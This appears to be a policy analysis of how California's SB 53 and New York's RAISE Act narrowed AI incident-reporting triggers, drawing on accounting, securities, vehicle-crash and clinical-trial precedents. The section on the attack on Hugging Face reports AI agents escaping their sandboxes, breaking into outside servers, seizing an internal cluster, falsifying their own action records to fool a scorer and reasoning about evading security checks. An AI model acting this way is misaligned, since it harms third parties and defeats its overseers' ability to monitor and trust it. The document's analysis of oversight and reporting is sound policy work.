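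Opponents of the September edits had little time to respond. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September, eight days after the date of the new text. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

### How New York came to use California's words

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California narrowed SB 53. That version barred developers from releasing a model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*. It also required developers to report stolen weights even if no one had been injured. Fines ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

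A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can offer to sign it if legislators agree to amend it afterwards. The details of these "chapter amendments" stay private during negotiations. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* cites people who had seen the document as saying that in December Governor Hochul sent the RAISE Act back with its text crossed out and replaced with wording almost identical to SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the act if legislators refused.

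The two sides compromised, with Hochul signing the original act on 19 December and its sponsors introducing the agreed changes in January. Their bill, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaces the entire original article, according to the New York State Senate's text. The Public Press counted 455 lines in the amendment, more than twice the length of the law it replaced, and found that its industry-friendly provisions were about a 95% match for California's text.

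Legislators won some things back. Hochul's draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident and required a report only once the incident had definitely occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors replaced these terms with the 72-hour deadline and a duty to report once a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also secured the requirement for detailed frameworks and the new office. But they lost the ban on unsafe releases, and fines fell by 90%. Route Fifty also reported that they lost a test based on computing costs, which would have covered firms that spend heavily on models but have little revenue.

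The law also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the requirement that a theft of weights cause death or injury. The 72-hour deadline does not apply to events outside that definition. The Public Press described the effect in both states as replacing early warning with a record of disasters after they happen. That description is accurate for stolen weights and loss of control, but slightly too strong overall, because a developer must still report some deception by a model before anyone is hurt.

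**Money and pressure.** Opponents of the RAISE Act spent heavily. The sponsors spoke of millions in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The Public Press gives more detail, partly from other outlets' reporting:

- Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, had more than $100 million and campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors, in his run for Congress.
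- The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz also supports, spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent text messages to New Yorkers in the weeks before Hochul's decision.
- Ron Conway, a principal backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, the head of the industry group Tech:NYC, helped Hochul raise campaign donations in San Francisco.

The $100 million fund was national, so it doesn't measure what the industry spent on this act. Supporters of AI regulation also raised money for Hochul. In October, Bores co-hosted an event, attended by AI experts and engineers, that raised nearly $250,000 for her re-election. None of this shows that a donation bought a particular change.

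The choice of wording is easier to trace in New York than in California. Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, confirmed to the Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach to incident reporting, and said "we could not get them to see our point of view". Axios reported that AI companies had been urging New York to follow SB 53. California had already enacted a text they preferred, so they did not need to draft a new one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. Illinois later adopted the same definition, so a condition that California added in the last weeks of its session is now in the laws of three states.

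### Other reasons for a narrower law

Legislators may have had their own reasons to accept these changes. Each of the usual explanations fits some of the changes better than others.

Security is a good reason to keep some details private. The trade groups compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. That concern could justify a less detailed public framework and confidential reports on internal use. It does not explain the narrower list of incidents, because the July amendments already exempted incident reports from the public records law. The groups argued in September that hackers might target the information held by the state, but hackers would gain little from a short statement that a theft took place.

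Legislators may also have worried that the agency would receive too many trivial reports. Under the July wording, "unauthorized access" to model weights could have included an employee opening a file without permission, and the deception clause could have covered minor cases in which a model misled its developer. An agency that receives hundreds of such reports may overlook a serious one. This is a reasonable defence of limiting the deception clause to cases that demonstrate greater risk, but a weaker defence of the injury requirement for stolen weights, since the legislature could have excluded trivial access by requiring a report only when someone copied or altered the weights.

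A related argument is that the burden should match the evidence of danger, which was still limited. Wiener himself described SB 53 as a "light touch", and a short law that developers follow may be worth more than an elaborate one they contest in court. The argument has some force against annual audits, particularly because experts doubted that there were enough qualified auditors. But the July text allowed for this by delaying audits until 2030. A legislature worried only about the supply of auditors could have delayed them further, and Illinois has since chosen 2028 for its own audits.

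**The need for a signature.** Newsom had already vetoed one AI safety bill, and Hochul reportedly threatened to veto another. A sponsor who expected a veto had to choose between a narrower law and no law, and Gounardes called the result in New York a pragmatic compromise. The threat of a veto explains why the sponsors gave way, but not why they had to give way on these particular clauses. It also means that lobbying can succeed against a popular bill, because opponents need to persuade only the governor. According to the Public Press, 73 of the 79 letters that New York legislators received about the original RAISE Act supported it.

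Anthropic's support suggests that not all developers wanted the weakest possible law. In its letter to the committee, the company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It said that SB 53 would turn practices that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed into legal duties, and would stop competition from eroding them. This is a benefit, since firms can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. But a law that mainly requires what firms already publish will reveal little new information at first. Anthropic was not on the committee's list of supporters in July but was on it in September. The amendments may have won it over, or it may have taken longer to decide.

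### The fight over stock options

American accounting rules are a well-documented example of the same process. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy company shares later at a fixed price. Under a rule from 1972, a company that granted options at the current share price recorded no expense for them. If its shares traded at $20, it could grant a million options to buy at $20 and record no expense, even if outside investors would have paid $8 for each option.

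In June 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes American accounting standards, proposed to end this by requiring companies to estimate the value of options when they granted them and deduct it from profits. The company in the example would have reported an $8 million expense, spread over the years in which employees earned the options.

Companies, venture capitalists and the large accounting firms fought the proposal. They argued that nobody could value employee options reliably and that lower reported profits would make it harder for young technology firms to raise money. The board received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile. In May 1994 the Senate passed a non-binding resolution against the proposal by 88 votes to 9. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who led the opposition in Congress, then introduced a bill that threatened the board's independence.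 It would have required the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve every new accounting standard.

The board gave way in December 1994. Its final standard, issued in October 1995, encouraged companies to record the expense but let them put the figure in a footnote instead, and nearly all did so. The board said it still thought recording the expense was better, but that the dispute had come to threaten private standard-setting. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Commission, had urged the board to retreat and later called that his biggest mistake there. The board tried again only after Enron and other accounting scandals. It made recording the expense compulsory in December 2004, although the House of Representatives had voted 312 to 111 that summer for a bill to restrict the requirement to a company's top five executives.

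The companies therefore delayed the rule by about ten years. Investors lost less information than the public did under SB 53, because they could still find the cost of the options in the footnote and adjust the profits themselves. The companies tried hard to keep the figure out of the main accounts, which suggests that they expected many readers not to do this.

In *Economic Consequences of Accounting for Stock-Based Compensation* (1996), Patricia Dechow, Amy Hutton and Richard Sloan used the board's public files to study why companies opposed the 1993 proposal. Companies that opposed it relied more heavily on options to pay their top executives than companies that did not. The researchers found little support for the opponents' stated concern about raising capital, and concluded that executives probably feared scrutiny of their own pay.

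Companies do not always lobby for higher reported profits. Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman found in 1978 that some large companies supported an inflation-accounting proposal that would have lowered theirs, which fitted the theory that high profits attract taxes and regulation. Karthik Ramanna's 2008 study of goodwill, the premium a company pays above the value of the identifiable assets it acquires, comes closer to showing how companies shape a rule to their advantage. Under a standard that the US Financial Accounting Standards Board adopted in 2001, companies reduce the recorded value of goodwill only when their own estimates indicate that it has fallen. Ramanna found that support for this approach was stronger among companies with more discretion in those estimates. AI developers have a similar interest in phrases such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", because they make the first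 judgement about whether an event qualifies.

These studies are better at explaining who lobbies than at measuring how much lobbying changes the rules. Researchers can read letters but seldom know what people said in meetings, and a standard-setter may change its mind because an objection is right. Employee options, for example, really were difficult to value. A company's self-interest is therefore a reason to check its argument rather than dismiss it.

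### Making changes traceable

The simplest safeguard is to publish a *redline*, a copy of the bill that marks every deletion and insertion. The California committee printed one in July, so readers can follow that month's changes word by word. In New York, the public learned of Hochul's redline only because people who had seen it talked to reporters. A legislature could also require the sponsor of any change to a trigger to describe an event that firms would no longer have to report. For SB 53, one such event would have been the theft of a model's weights by a foreign government that had not yet used them to hurt anyone. Legislators would then have known that the amendment excluded such thefts, though they might still have accepted it.

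People also need time to read a redline. California's constitution already requires legislators to publish a bill's final text for 72 hours before they vote on it, and SB 53 met that requirement comfortably. A longer period for amendments to definitions would help outside experts more, but legislatures will want exceptions near the end of a session, when important amendments often arrive.

A second safeguard is a public log of who proposed which words. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993 to govern the White House's review of federal regulations, is a partial model. It required the reviewing office to log its contacts with outsiders about a draft rule, and agencies to identify the substantive changes made during the review, including those the office had suggested. A similar rule for legislation would cover wording proposed by companies, trade groups and campaigners.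 Lobbyists could avoid it by making suggestions over the telephone, and a sponsor could present borrowed words as their own. The log would therefore work better if lobbyists had to file any text they proposed, with penalties for leaving it out. Everyone could still lobby, and a company with a sound objection could show that it had raised it.

Publicity alone may not be enough. The stock-option proposal failed even though the board had published its drafts and the letters it received. A statute can also let a regulator correct a definition that proves too narrow. SB 53 lost its version of this power along with the Attorney General's authority over coverage. New York's office can write rules, but a general rulemaking power may not let an agency broaden a definition set by statute. The law would need to expressly authorise the regulator to add new kinds of incident.

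The trade groups objected that such a power would let officials without technical expertise make decisions that belong to elected legislators. A legislature can meet much of this objection by limiting the power. It could require the regulator to identify a type of event that the existing definition misses, consult the public and publish its reasons. It could also let the regulator add triggers but not remove them, so that companies don't get a second chance to narrow the law. Companies would still lobby the regulator, and might ask legislators to threaten its powers or budget, as Lieberman's bill threatened the accounting board. But if only a new statute could reverse the regulator's decision, they would have to win a recorded vote.

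## Defining a reportable incident

California's legislature narrowed SB 53's definition of a reportable incident in September 2025. The definition had its first prominent test in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The state's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. One clause of the definition could support the opposite conclusion, and some other rules would probably have required a report because they have a different kind of trigger.

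### Four kinds of trigger

- **Realised harm.** The firm reports once someone has died, suffered injury or lost property.
- **A listed event.** The firm reports whenever a named thing happens, such as the theft of a model's weights, whatever the result.
- **The firm's judgement.** The firm reports if it concludes that an event is serious enough, for example because it is "material".
- **A near miss.** The firm reports an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

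Legislators often combine lists of reportable events with harm triggers. British workplace law lists specific near misses, so an employer must report the collapse of a crane even if nobody is hurt. SB 53's clause on model weights also lists an event, but it applies only if the event results in death or bodily injury, which makes it a harm trigger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Each agent (a running copy of a model that can use software tools) was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents, but the agents got around both restrictions.

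METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent researchers into OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages through a shared channel and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Those agents mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had also falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale.

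According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI. OpenAI identified the link on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

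### Applying SB 53

The clause on stolen or altered weights did not apply because nobody died or was injured. It would not have applied even if the agents had copied the weights of OpenAI's most capable model. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a broader version that, in the text on FindLaw, also covers unauthorised access to weights that results in property damage. But that version helps determine which employees the law protects, not what a developer must report.

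The clause on catastrophic harm did not apply because the damage was too small. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests losses near the $1 billion threshold. The attack otherwise fits the clause well, since the agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, two of the three forms that a catastrophic risk can take. The statute counts intangible property, according to the copy on Counsel Stack, so the value of stolen data could count toward the threshold. A fall in a company's share price could not, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

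Loss of control is the plainest description of what happened, but this clause also requires a death or bodily injury.

The remaining clause, on deception, requires no harm, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* oversimplifies when it says developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. Whether the clause applied depends on what the agents were trying to deceive, what OpenAI's test was designed to elicit, and whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

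The falsified records are good evidence of deceptive techniques, but it is less clear that the agents used those techniques against OpenAI's controls or monitoring. In the cases METR saw, agents that explained why they wanted to alter their records were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task. A scorer grades a test, so a lawyer could argue that it neither controls nor monitors the model. But METR also found that agents frequently reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's. They rarely reasoned about evading people, but the clause does not require the model to deceive a person.

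The law excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. A summary of frontier AI regulations by METR also describes the exclusion as covering tests designed to elicit deception. KQED reported that the exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it is narrower than that, because OpenAI's test measured whether models could break into target software. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with weakened safeguards invites a model to get round controls of every kind. On that reading, though, the exclusion would cover most tests of dangerous skills, and the words "this behavior" would barely limit it.

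The condition about increased risk gives OpenAI its best defence. The deception itself must demonstrate the increase, and the false entries METR found were small trials that the attack does not seem to have depended on. But developers rely on records of agents' actions to notice and investigate attacks, so agents that can falsify those records are more dangerous. METR could not rule out that it had missed more sophisticated falsification, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". The statute provides no baseline for "materially increased" and no way to measure the increase, so a developer could conclude in good faith that the clause was not met, although it arguably was.

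The state took the second view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. METR published its findings about the falsified records 16 days later. A spokesperson for the office then told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but it does not explain how the office read the deception clause. Developers have little other guidance, since the Cal OES page for submitting incident reports does not explain the threshold.

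SB 53's July 2025 text would probably have covered the attack, because its deception clause did not require increased risk. The text also covered a loss of control that caused property loss, and the cost of repairing Hugging Face's systems might have qualified as property loss.

### The same attack under other rules

New York's original RAISE Act would probably also have required a report. It listed several kinds of event, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls. The developer had to report such an event within 72 hours if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. The developer would still have had to judge the risk, but it would have considered the whole attack, not only how the agents deceived it. Senator Wiener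 told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack too. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill defined a safety incident in very similar terms.

The final RAISE Act uses California's definition, so the answer is uncertain there too, although New York's new office could write a rule defining "materially increased."

European law is harder to apply. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm to have already happened. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a specific purpose and did not adapt it when they added the chapter on general-purpose models. The attack did not cause a death or disrupt critical infrastructure, but it might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data-protection duties if the private data included personal information.

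The Code of Practice fits better because it gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, such as cyberattacks. But it is unclear whether the Code covered the models in this attack. The Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if it was on the EU market at the time, the Code probably required a report.

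Under the FRONTIER Act proposed in Congress, unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

| Rule | Main kind of trigger | Was the attack reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 53; final RAISE Act; Illinois act** | Realised harm, except for deception, which depends on judgement | No, according to Cal OES on SB 53; arguably yes under the deception clause |
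| **SB 53, July 2025 text** | Listed events, some requiring harm | Probably |
| **Original RAISE Act** | Listed events, plus a judgement about risk | Probably |
| **EU AI Act** | Realised harm | Uncertain |
| **EU Code of Practice** | Listed events and realised harm | Probably, if it covered one of the models |
| **Proposed FRONTIER Act** | Listed events, most without harm | Yes, as a loss of control |

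### What followed in California

At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The law makes this difficult to find out. If no developer has reported an incident, it could be because none has occurred, the definition is too narrow, or developers are breaking the law.

On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI developer to call for changes to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. This misdescribes the gap in one respect, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already covers a model's development and use, and its reporting form includes a question about whether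 an incident involved internal use. In July, the law instead lacked a reporting trigger that did not depend on injury or on a judgement about risk.

In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief set out a more precise proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Under this proposal, a developer should promptly notify affected parties in writing when, during development or evaluation, its model gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. Because this listed event does not require injury, the proposal would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

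The proposal is still narrow. It would not cover the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster, or an escape onto the internet that harmed nobody. The notice would go to the victim, who in this case had detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Lehane also supported federal reporting of "other serious AI incidents", but said OpenAI was still working out which ones.

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), but an executive order cannot rewrite a definition in a statute. Legislators questioned AI executives again in October and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report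 on carrying out SB 53, still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

Other incidents that SB 53 had not covered also came to light. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI's prompt announcement in July is therefore weak evidence that developers will reveal such events when the law does not require it.

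### Materiality in practice: the SEC's cyber rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule in July 2023 that requires public companies to disclose material cybersecurity incidents. A company must file within four business days, counted from when it decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers the intrusion. It must make that decision "without unreasonable delay".

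This trigger measures how much an incident matters to shareholders, as a case at Microsoft shows. In January 2024 the company discovered that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had been reading senior executives' emails. It reported the intrusion under the new rule, but stated that its operations had not been materially affected and that it had not yet determined whether an effect on its finances was reasonably likely. In April, the federal cybersecurity agency found that the hackers had taken correspondence between Microsoft and government agencies, and called this a grave and unacceptable risk to those agencies. Both assessments could be correct, because an intrusion can endanger a government without mattering much to the shareholders of a company with more than $200 billion in annual revenue.

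Other companies filed reports about incidents they called immaterial or had not finished assessing. The law firm Paul Hastings reviewed disclosures from roughly the first year and found that fewer than one in ten described a material impact. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different section of the form for such cases, because investors might otherwise assume every incident in the cybersecurity section was material. Many companies did so.

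In the early results, some companies reported too readily, probably because they feared that the SEC would later disagree with their judgement. This doesn't fit the simple prediction that firms use their discretion to stay silent. But outsiders cannot see the incidents that a company judged immaterial and did not report, so the filings cannot show how many it should have reported. The SEC can rely on some outside checks. Hackers may publish stolen data, state laws require notice to people whose personal information has been stolen, and shareholders can sue. An AI developer that decides an agent's deception did not "materially" increase catastrophic risk faces fewer of these checks.

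Materiality has a more settled meaning in securities law than in AI incident reporting. Courts have spent decades deciding what a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can compare a loss with their revenue. No court has interpreted "materially increased catastrophic risk", and developers have no accepted way to calculate such an increase.

### A list of events: the crash-reporting order

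Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated vehicles and certain driver-assistance systems. A company originally had one day to report a crash if someone died or needed hospital treatment, the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle needed towing. Companies reported less serious crashes of fully automated vehicles monthly. They had to report a crash even if they did not think the automated system was to blame.

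The order covers any crash in which a driver-assistance system was in use at any time during the previous 30 seconds. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash by claiming that the system was not involved because it switched itself off just before the impact.

In roughly the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, of which 273 involved Teslas. They also reported 130 crashes involving more fully automated vehicles. NHTSA warned that these figures could not show which company's cars were safest, because they did not account for how far each company's cars had driven and because Tesla learned of more crashes from data its cars send back automatically. A listed event still goes unreported if the firm never learns about it.

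The reports were more useful for finding patterns. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reported crashes in which the cars' most advanced driver-assistance system was in use in poor visibility. Each manufacturer report described one crash, but the agency could compare them.

The order also helped the government penalise an incomplete report. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash but left out the dragging. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Because the order clearly covered the crash, Cruise could not argue that it had judged the event too minor to report.

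The disadvantage is that companies file many reports about crashes that reveal little, such as another driver rear-ending a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA responded in 2025 by extending the shortest reporting deadline from one day to five and no longer requiring reports of some minor crashes.

The comparison between the SEC and NHTSA rules is imperfect. A crash is easier to recognise than a model escaping its restrictions, and the SEC publishes its reports for investors, who have little use for reports of immaterial incidents. But the confidential reports that AI developers send to state agencies are more like crash reports than SEC reports, because officials read them to find hazards.

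### Too many reports or too few

A near-miss trigger could have revealed the problem weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI's timeline shows that an agent left a message for other agents on 12 May, an agent reached the internet without permission on 26 May, and agents gained administrator access to an internal service on 26 June. A rule requiring a report within 15 days of the unauthorised internet access would have made the report due on 10 June, a month before the attack began.

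The report might not have prevented anything. A team inside OpenAI noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant they were. A legal duty might have forced someone senior to look at them together, but it would not have given Cal OES the power to stop the tests.

The case against wide triggers is that agents misbehave often and in large numbers. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. If developers reported every such action across the tens of thousands of agents in a large experiment, an agency with a few staff could not read the reports. A developer might also hide a serious event among hundreds of trivial ones.

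Part of this problem comes from how a rule counts incidents. The attack on Hugging Face involved 700 agents but was one incident. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat a departure from a rule by one agent, or by a coordinated group of them, as a single incident, and a statute could do the same. METR had documented 44 incidents of agents from major developers breaking out of tests, faking results or acting against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That is surely an undercount, but even several times as many reports would be manageable.

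A rough calculation shows why the reporting threshold should be low. Suppose a short report costs $20,000 to write and read, the catastrophe it warns of would cost $1 billion, and an early warning has a 10% chance of preventing it. If the danger is real, the warning is worth $100 million, so the report is worth its cost when the chance of real danger exceeds $20,000 ÷ $100 million, or 1 in 5,000. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation ignores the attention each extra report takes from the others. But an event could be worth reporting even if the developer thinks it falls well short of "materially increased catastrophic risk".

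Regulators also notice sooner when a trigger is too wide than when it is too narrow. A wide trigger brings in trivial reports, which the agency can see and respond to by narrowing it, as NHTSA did. But the agency receives no reports of the incidents a narrow trigger excludes, and may not find out about them until a disaster or a journalist reveals what it missed. This favours starting with a wide trigger, particularly where reports are short and confidential.

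For AI agents, a rule could require a report whenever a frontier model, during development, testing or use, gains access to a system, network or communication channel that it was not authorised to use, whether or not harm results. This would have covered the internet access in May and the attack in July. However, a developer could avoid reporting anything by giving its agents sweeping permissions in advance. Only the owner of an outside system should therefore be able to authorise access to it. Access to the developer's own systems should be judged against written limits that the developer set before the run began. If it set no limits, any internet access should count as unauthorised.

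The developer's judgement would affect only how quickly and in how much detail it reports an incident. An intrusion into another organisation's systems, a theft of model weights or the falsification of monitoring records could require a report within 72 hours. Minor escapes that reached nothing outside the developer's test systems could go into a monthly list, with one line on each. A developer that underestimated an event would report it late or in too little detail, but the agency would still know about it and could ask for more.

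## Fixing measures before results are known

A regulator learns of a dangerous capability only through scores on tests that the developer designs, whereas an intrusion happens whether or not anyone measures it. Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that gives a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. If the developer chooses its test of "substantial help" after seeing the model's scores on several tests, it can pick one on which the model scored low and avoid adding the safeguards.

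Medical researchers face a similar temptation when they test a drug, and their main defence is *prespecification*. Before they know any results, they record what they will measure, how, and what will count as success. *Outcome switching* means reporting measures other than the prespecified ones without declaring the change. According to *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, researchers may omit the main outcome they registered, add a new one, swap a main outcome with a secondary one, or measure the same outcome at a different time.

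### Why switching misleads

Suppose a company tests a useless drug and measures ten outcomes, such as blood pressure, heart attacks and days in hospital. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. The drug therefore has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it appears to work on at least one of the ten is

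1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

A company that names one outcome in advance and reports it has a 5% chance of misleading its readers. That chance rises to 40% if the company measures ten outcomes and reports whichever looks best, yet its paper can look exactly the same. The 40% figure is lower when outcomes move together, as real ones tend to, and higher when researchers can also choose among time points, groups of patients and statistical methods.

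### The COMPare project

Medical journals have endorsed prespecification for years. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether five leading medical journals enforced it: the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*. All five were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials. Under CONSORT, authors should report every prespecified outcome, and declare and explain any change.

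The team checked every trial that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015. A researcher looked for each trial's protocol dated before the trial began. If there was none, they used a later protocol with a log of changes or, as a last resort, the registry entry as it stood before the trial began. They then searched the paper and its appendices for each planned outcome and noted any unplanned ones. A second researcher checked the coding, and a senior member of the team repeated it. The team counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change, so a paper could depart from its plan to any extent and still pass if it declared every change.

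Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a correction. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and included only 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing the additions, an average of more than five per trial. The 87% figure includes minor lapses, so it is not the share of trials that reached the wrong conclusion. But about 19% of the trials left out at least one main outcome entirely.

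The team sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters (40%), after a median of 99 days. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA* published none. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days, and the other two journals published all of theirs online. The only formal correction of a trial's outcomes was in the *BMJ*.

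A table in *COMPare* quotes the journal editors' explanations. The *New England Journal* said that it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, that it lacked space for every outcome, and that interested readers could compare a paper with its protocol themselves. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries more a problem for the people who run the registries. *Annals* wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be wrong. *The Lancet* left it to the authors to reply.

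Lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting planned outcomes, because the papers reported five unplanned ones each. Readers could check the papers themselves, but this took the team one to seven hours per trial. *Annals* was right that plans can be wrong, but CONSORT already lets authors declare changes to them.

Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters, and Goldacre and colleagues judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some cited protocols that the public could not see. One team said its paper had promised to publish the missing outcomes later, but the paper contained no such promise. Others stressed how hard trials are to run, or said they had not meant to manipulate anything.

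A team that had tested drugs for high blood pressure argued, more convincingly, that it had fixed its analysis plan before "unblinding", when researchers learn which patients received which drug. A change before that point cannot depend on which drug did better, so it is much less worrying than a later one, although the paper should still declare it. AI developers have no such safe period, because testers can see a model's score as soon as a run ends, so they need to fix the plan before the first run.

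Goldacre and colleagues were judging replies to their own criticism, so their verdict on the tone of those replies deserves some caution. Their coding is more reliable. They published all of it, and although the authors and editors they had criticized had good reason to look for mistakes, only two errors were found among 756 discrepancies.

In 2015, Christopher Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 studies that compared trials' planned and published outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a main outcome. Eight of the studies examined the effect on statistical significance and found that switching outcomes favoured significant results in half the trials.

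More recent studies have found similar problems:

- *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (2023) examined 292 trials at German university hospitals. Researchers made a major change to a main outcome after the start in 23% of them, and some change in 55%.
- *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 trials on digestive and liver diseases (27%). The most common was a change in when researchers measured the outcome.
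- *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (2023) found discrepancies in 45 of 102 comparisons between registered and published outcomes. The authors had not justified any of them, though many were working in haste.

These studies counted discrepancies differently, so they cannot establish a trend, but they give little sign that the problem has gone away.

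### What registration changed, and how researchers get round it

Registration may have made trial results more reliable despite these lapses. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered the main outcomes of the later trials on the newly opened ClinicalTrials.gov.

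This comparison cannot prove that registration caused the fall, because other things changed at the same time. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left new drugs less room to help. Earlier trials may already have identified the most effective drugs, and researchers may have adopted stricter methods for other reasons. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some explanations, such as a change in how many trials used a placebo. But because the later trials were registered and the earlier ones were not, they could not compare registered and unregistered trials from the same period.

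Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. This supports the explanation more directly, because without a registered main outcome the researchers could have presented these trials as successes, though they might not have.

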